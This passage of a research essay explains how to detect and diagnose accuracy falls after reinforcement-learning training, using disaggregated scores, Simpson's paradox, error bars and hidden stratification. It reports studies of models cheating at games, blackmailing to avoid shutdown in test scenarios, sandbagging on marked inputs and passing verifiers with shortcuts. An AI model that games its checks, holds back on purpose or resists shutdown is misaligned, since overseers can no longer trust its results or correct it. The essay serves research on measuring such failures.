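| Model | Opened the solution | Exploited a bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edited opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
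| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 |

A model that rarely uses one kind of hack may often use another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never read its opponent's instructions but exploited a bug in more than a third of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly the reverse. The bug figures come from only about 25 runs per model, so small differences between them are unreliable.

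Prompts also affected how often models hacked. Roth and colleagues varied the instructions for five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle. Telling a model to follow the rules lowered its hack rate, and explicitly forbidding hacks lowered it further but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace the model if it lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini even hacked less under greater pressure.

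The largest change came in a Wordle test where the solution was hidden in a file. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in no runs when they had to find it themselves. The models may have interpreted the prompt as permission to open the file, in which case doing so would hardly count as cheating.

For most models and games, hacking also became more common as difficulty increased. We would expect this if training had rewarded cheating mainly on problems the models couldn't solve. But Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so we can't tell from their results how the behaviour arose or whether developers had tried to correct it in training.

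### How far a correction carries

Training that corrects a behaviour on the inputs it covers may not correct it on others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenarios they acted on their own with tools. The researchers now think that this difference was largely responsible, and that the models fell back on patterns from their original training text, including science fiction about AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

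Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios similar to the test lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so a developer who measured only the original test would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved.

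A less similar dataset, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma but didn't have to act itself, generalised better. Training on it produced the same improvement on the test with about a tenth as much text as the smaller scenario dataset, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

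Changing the format of the training prompts also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to some of the chats used in reinforcement learning and made the background instructions more varied. The tools were no use for the requests, but misbehaviour in the test scenarios fell faster during training. The paper describes this improvement as small but significant in its results section, but as substantial in its introduction.

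These methods have not solved the general problem. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who found only that some kinds of training carry over much further than others.

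### A fall does not reveal intent

In one 2026 experiment, researchers prepared a model to hold back on marked inputs, then trained it with rewards for accuracy and tool use. Its tool use rose, but it became less accurate on the marked inputs. A fall in accuracy on some inputs doesn't by itself show that a model is holding back, because an auxiliary reward, a faulty checker or interference from other inputs can produce the same pattern. For example, the calculation that produced the search assistant's collapse on hard arithmetic contained only rewards and starting probabilities, with no goal or plan.

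## How can a fall on some inputs be found and its cause identified?

Finding a fall requires scoring each kind of input and each reward component separately, on the same questions before and after training. Further experiments are needed to identify the cause, because an auxiliary reward, a faulty verifier and interference can all produce similar scores.

### Scores by component and context

Suppose the developers of the search assistant test it on the same 1,000 questions before and after training, and a search still earns a bonus of 0.3.

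| Context | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Searched before | Searched after | Total reward before | Total reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 900 | 50% | 60% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 57% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.84 |

Average accuracy rises by seven points even though accuracy on arithmetic falls by 20 points. Splitting only the total reward by context would not reveal this loss, because the total rises on arithmetic too. Averaging each component over all questions would not reveal it either, because both correctness and searching increase. The developers need to split the reward by component and context together, which is called *disaggregation* here.

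Separating the reward components matters even within one context. In a run described in *REASONING GYM* (2025), the reward spiked early because of a format reward worth 0.2 points, while a correct answer earned 1 point. Leng and colleagues also track how often each auxiliary reward ranks two passing responses in the same order as the primary reward.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets a formal specification. The reward mixed several behaviours, which Tan had to separate. A program earned 1 if it passed the verifier and 0.1 if it only compiled. The average on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The first figure could mean that 2.2% of the programs passed and the rest failed to compile, or that 22%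 compiled and none passed. The second is less ambiguous, because at least 53% must have passed.

A program could pass without solving the intended task. Tan read the model's answers to five held-out tasks and found two kinds of shortcut. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

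Tan also defines a stricter measure of success, which rejects programs that change the specification or switch off the verifier. This measure would not reject either shortcut, because the model did not change the specification. Tan therefore had to filter the tasks themselves, and kept 1,149 of the 2,334 in a larger benchmark.

One can find out why accuracy is low in each context by logging individual attempts. For each attempt by the search agent, Verma recorded the dataset, the reward components, the search queries and the type of failure. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the agent often found the right evidence but worded the final answer imprecisely. On PopQA it failed to find pages about obscure subjects, and on MuSiQue it didn't complete the necessary chain of searches.

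### When the mix of inputs changes

An average can rise even if accuracy falls on every kind of input:

| Inputs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 78% | 50% | 80% |
| Hard | 20% | 18% | 50% | 20% |
| All | 50% | 66% | 100% | 100% |

With the original mix, the average would have fallen to 48%. It rose to 66% only because the second sample contained more easy inputs.

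Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) traces similar observations back to Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains that the reversal comes from averaging over groups of different sizes and is not a logical contradiction.

Some authors use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) studied whether training a model to be fairer about one attribute made it less fair about others. The overall results showed no harm, but in ambiguous contexts the model became significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but if the test questions stayed the same, their mix didn't change, and ordinary averaging hid the losses, as in the arithmetic example.

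In reinforcement learning, the mix of training prompts changes when the trainer chooses prompts according to how well the policy is doing. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) lists methods that select prompts by estimated difficulty, uncertainty or recent rewards, since the policy learns little from groups of responses with nearly equal scores. Dropping problems that the policy never solves raises the average training score, and dropping problems it always solves lowers it, even if the policy doesn't change.

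*Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives a detailed example from models trained to fix software bugs. The trainer permanently removed a task once all eight attempts in a group succeeded. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average reward on the remaining tasks was 0.437 at step 250 and 0.258 at step 450, which looks like a collapse. To correct for the changing mix, the paper counts every removed task as solved:

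adjusted reward = (m + (D − m) × average on remaining tasks) ÷ D

D is the original number of tasks and m is the number removed. The trainer had removed 35.3% of the tasks by step 250 and 48% by step 450, so the adjusted rewards at those steps are 0.636 and 0.614. These values make performance seem almost steady, but 0.48 of the 0.614 comes from assuming that the model can still solve the removed tasks.

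The researchers tested that assumption on 900 tasks removed by step 350, with four attempts at each. The model's average reward fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. A 9-billion-parameter model trained under the same rule stayed at about 0.96. The smaller model had got worse at tasks it had mastered, which neither version of the training average could show.

Some of this fall came from malformed or cut-off output, which earned −1. On one of the three datasets, these failures rose from 3 to 28 of 1,200 attempts. Even if the model would otherwise have solved all of those tasks, the increase would account for only about four of the ten points lost.

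A fixed evaluation set prevents Simpson's paradox because each context keeps the same share of the questions. The contexts must stay fixed too. If "hard" means "rarely solved by the current policy", problems move between groups during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tabulates these moves, with each problem's original difficulty in the rows and its later difficulty in the columns.

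### Falls that are only chance

On 100 arithmetic questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 30%. The standard error measures how much such a difference would typically vary by chance. If the results before and after training are independent, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068

The fall is therefore about 2.9 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance in a single comparison.

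*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the results question by question, which is usually more precise. If 25 answers changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the standard error drops to about 0.051, so the same fall is 3.9 standard errors. Related questions need to be treated as a cluster, because ten versions of one sum provide less information than ten unrelated sums.

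*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40% to 60%. If that applied here, 2.9 standard errors would really be between 1.2 and 1.8. The paper also checks for false alarms by sampling the same model twice and comparing the results as if they came from two models. Any fall in that comparison is noise.

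The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of contexts. Suppose training had no effect in any of 50 contexts, and the developers flag any difference of more than two standard errors. Each context has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to fall, so on average about one will. If the contexts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%.

A simple correction divides the usual 5% error rate by 50, which raises the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors. The fall on arithmetic would exceed this threshold if the developers compared the two sets of results question by question, but not if they treated them as independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, offers two less strict corrections, Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. The library applies them to every comparison, including those the user might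 prefer not to report.

Another safeguard is to test a suspected context on new questions. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for features of questions that go with a model's errors. They searched one part of the data, then kept a feature only if it showed a difference of at least ten points in the same direction in the rest. When they shuffled the errors so that any finding would be false, a Benjamini–Hochberg search returned at least one feature in 5% to 7% of trials. The check on held-out data cut this to about 1.5%.

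Their main experiment shows why new data is necessary. Of the six differences they confirmed, the three largest all shrank on the held-out questions, while the three smallest grew. But the check also misses many real effects. With only 115 to 160 questions, their own procedure confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. (They compared groups of questions at one moment, but the same problems arise when comparing changes over time.)

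### Problems chosen for their early scores

Selecting problems on which the policy did well can create an apparent fall without any training. Suppose a policy solves each of 1,000 problems 70% of the time. With eight attempts at each, it will solve about 58 of them on all eight attempts by luck. If the developers label those 58 "mastered" and test them again, accuracy will be about 70%, a fall of 30 points.

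Low scores tend to rise for the same reason. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) selected 147 problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row. Given eight new attempts at each, the model solved 2.2% of them at least once.

Chance failures can be mistaken for forgetting. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested problems that a model had earlier solved on every attempt, and 21% of the 1,275 retests included a failure. That figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model whose chance of solving a problem stays at 97% will fail at least once in eight attempts about 22% of the time.

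A second experiment by Qin and colleagues is more convincing. Starting from one checkpoint, they returned the same mastered problems to training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. Compared with immediate review, longer delays left fewer problems that the model still solved on every attempt. Both groups contained the same problems, so selection can't explain the difference.

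*Arctic-SWE* separates luck from forgetting by retesting the removed tasks twice. If the trainer had removed them after lucky streaks, their score would already have been low at the first retest. It was about 0.95, so luck explains at most a few points of the drop and none of the further ten points lost by step 500.

*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models got up to 25% of benchmark questions wrong at the end of training after solving them at an earlier checkpoint. Some of this could be luck. A model that always has a 20% chance of solving a question, and answers it once at each of eight checkpoints, has a 63% chance of being right at least once and then wrong at the last checkpoint.

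For multiple-choice tests, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) subtracts the number of right-to-wrong changes that lucky guesses would produce. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, its formula attributes two percentage points to guessing, although the paper's example implies about four.

### How many questions and training runs

Verma found that small tests were unreliable for choosing between versions of the search agent. One version scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions when tested on about 36 questions from each. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and the ranking of some similar versions changed.

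At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error for a single score is about ±16 points with 36 questions and ±4.4 with 500. For the difference between two independent scores on 500 questions each, it is ±6.2. Detecting a five-point gap would therefore require a question-by-question comparison or a larger test, although Verma concludes that 500 questions can reveal one. A context that makes up a tenth of a 500-question test has only 50 questions, which gives a margin of about ±14 points for a single score.

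A late drop in average reward may be noise. In Tan's run, the average reward on held-out tasks fell from a peak of 0.581 to 0.539 by the end, which Tan interprets as a sign of overfitting. With one attempt at each of 265 tasks, that drop is only about one standard error if the samples are independent. The peak was also the best of about 100 evaluations, so it was probably partly luck. Overfitting is still plausible because the training reward kept rising.

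More questions can show whether one trained model got worse at arithmetic. To find out whether the training recipe tends to cause that, developers need several runs with different random seeds. Verma gives a formula for the number of runs needed per recipe:

runs ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² ÷ Δ²

Here Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seeds. The two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With Verma's σ of five points, detecting a five-point difference takes about 16 runs per recipe, and detecting a two-point difference takes 99. By this formula, one run per recipe is enough to detect a 20-point difference. But σ can't be estimated from a single run, and it may well be larger for a small context than for the overall average.

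### Choosing the contexts

Developers can group inputs by difficulty, subject or features of the prompt, or let an algorithm find clusters. Any of these groupings can miss the inputs on which performance falls. Suppose 5% of arithmetic questions contain a currency symbol, and accuracy on them drops from 60% to 20% while accuracy on the others rises by two points. Accuracy on arithmetic as a whole falls by only 0.1 points.

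Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model had apparently learned to recognise patients doctors had already treated.

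The model scored 0.87 overall, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected the patients who least needed a diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. Experts can label groups in advance, but only the ones they think of. Someone can look for patterns in the model's errors, but may overlook rare groups. An algorithm can cluster inputs that the model represents in similar ways, but it will miss a group that the model doesn't separate from the rest. Clustering worked well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, it failed to separate images with metal hardware, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

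Even imperfect clusters can give a better estimate of accuracy on the worst group than the overall average does. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) found that the gap between worst-cluster and worst-group accuracy was, on average, less than half the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy. For example, if overall accuracy is 90% and worst-group accuracy is 60%, worst-cluster accuracy would typically be within 15 points of 60%.

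Nobody can confirm that a list of contexts is complete without already knowing where the model is weak. *EvalTree* (2025), which sorts test questions into a tree of skills, therefore tested its method on artificial results with planted weaknesses and measured how many it found.

These methods search for low accuracy, so they can miss a fall that leaves accuracy high. For example, if accuracy on one context drops from 95% to 85% while the average is 60%, the context still looks strong after training. To find such a fall, developers would have to search for changes in accuracy between the models before and after training.

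Based on the theory of added rewards, developers can start before training by sampling the starting model to find contexts where responses that earn the auxiliary reward tend to be wrong. Choosing this short list in advance reduces false alarms. Developers can then cluster separate data to look for contexts they didn't expect. This combination is an inference from the theory and the research on clustering, and it would not find every context harmed by interference or by a faulty verifier.

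### Testing for the cause

The easiest thing to check is the scoring program. Verma evaluated a model on grade-school mathematics with a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer and made the model seem broken. With a higher limit, long reasoning turned off and stricter answer extraction, the model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for the starting model. This error was in the evaluation, but the same mistake in a training reward would penalise correct answers.

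Developers can test a reward program on answers they know to be right or wrong, written in several formats, and check that right answers receive higher rewards. This test would have caught the flipped sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment before training began.

A scoring program that works as intended may still misgrade some inputs. A better judge, such as an expert or a more thorough set of tests, can regrade a sample of answers from the affected context. The sample must include answers from before and after training, because a stricter judge may give both lower scores, so low scores on the later answers alone would not show a change.

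Developers can test an auxiliary reward by repeating the training without it, as Leng and colleagues did. The rerun can fail for a new reason, however. Verma's search agent collapsed after training on its primary reward alone. Verma also planned to remove the auxiliary components one at a time, but the run without grounding ran out of memory, the run without the search cost was paused, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

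Developers can test for interference by training on the affected context alone, with about as many updates on it as in the original run. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a similar method, though to choose better training data rather than to explain a fall. It trained models on problems of different difficulty separately, and even on one problem at a time. Training on easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full set, so the hard problems seem to have reduced the benefit.

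Removing only one possible cause can lead to the wrong conclusion about what caused a fall. For example, suppose the search assistant, which gets 84% of arithmetic questions right without a search and 64% with one, can't tell arithmetic questions from news questions. The table shows what happens to its arithmetic accuracy in four training runs.

| Training questions | With the search bonus | Without it |
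|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | Falls | Rises |
| Arithmetic and news | Falls | Falls |

Searching raises the reward on arithmetic questions because of the bonus, and it raises the average reward because it helps so much with news questions. Either effect alone is enough to lower arithmetic accuracy. A developer who removed only the bonus or only the news questions would therefore still see low accuracy, and would wrongly conclude that the bonus, or interference from the news questions, was harmless.

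If the fall seems to depend on a feature of the prompt, developers can remove or reword that feature and leave the question otherwise unchanged. This requires no further training. Khalifa and colleagues did this with the note that permitted cheating.

*Arctic-SWE* made a similar comparison by changing the test environment. Without network access or the project's history, a 27-billion-parameter model passed 50% of 60 trials. With both, it passed 65%, but it used a loophole in 19 of the 39 successful trials, such as copying the official fix from the history. The increase in the pass rate is only about 1.7 standard errors, so the records of individual trials are stronger evidence.

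The last table matches each possible cause with its typical signs and a test. More than one cause may be present.

| Possible cause | Typical signs | Test | Use in published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or a changed mix | The fall disappears on new samples from a fixed set | Retest the same questions with new attempts | Yes, by *Arctic-SWE*; Verma used a larger test |
| Error in the scoring program | A sudden fall, often in one answer format or in long answers | Score known right and wrong answers; check the reward's sign and parsing | Verma corrected parsing and length limits in an evaluation; the sign check is an inference |
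| Auxiliary reward outweighs the primary | The auxiliary reward rises in the same context as accuracy falls | Retrain without the auxiliary reward | Yes, by Leng and colleagues, but mainly to measure shortfalls |
| Verifier wrong on some inputs | The recorded score holds or rises while true accuracy falls | Regrade answers from before and after training with a better judge | Yes, by Egashira and colleagues, with planted errors |
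| Interference from other inputs | Accuracy falls without a gain in auxiliary reward there, often while other contexts improve | Train on the context alone | Only similar tests, such as training by difficulty or the delayed review by Qin and colleagues |
| Behaviour tied to a prompt feature | The fall occurs only when the feature is present | Remove or reword the feature | Yes, for cheating; its use to explain a fall in accuracy is an inference |
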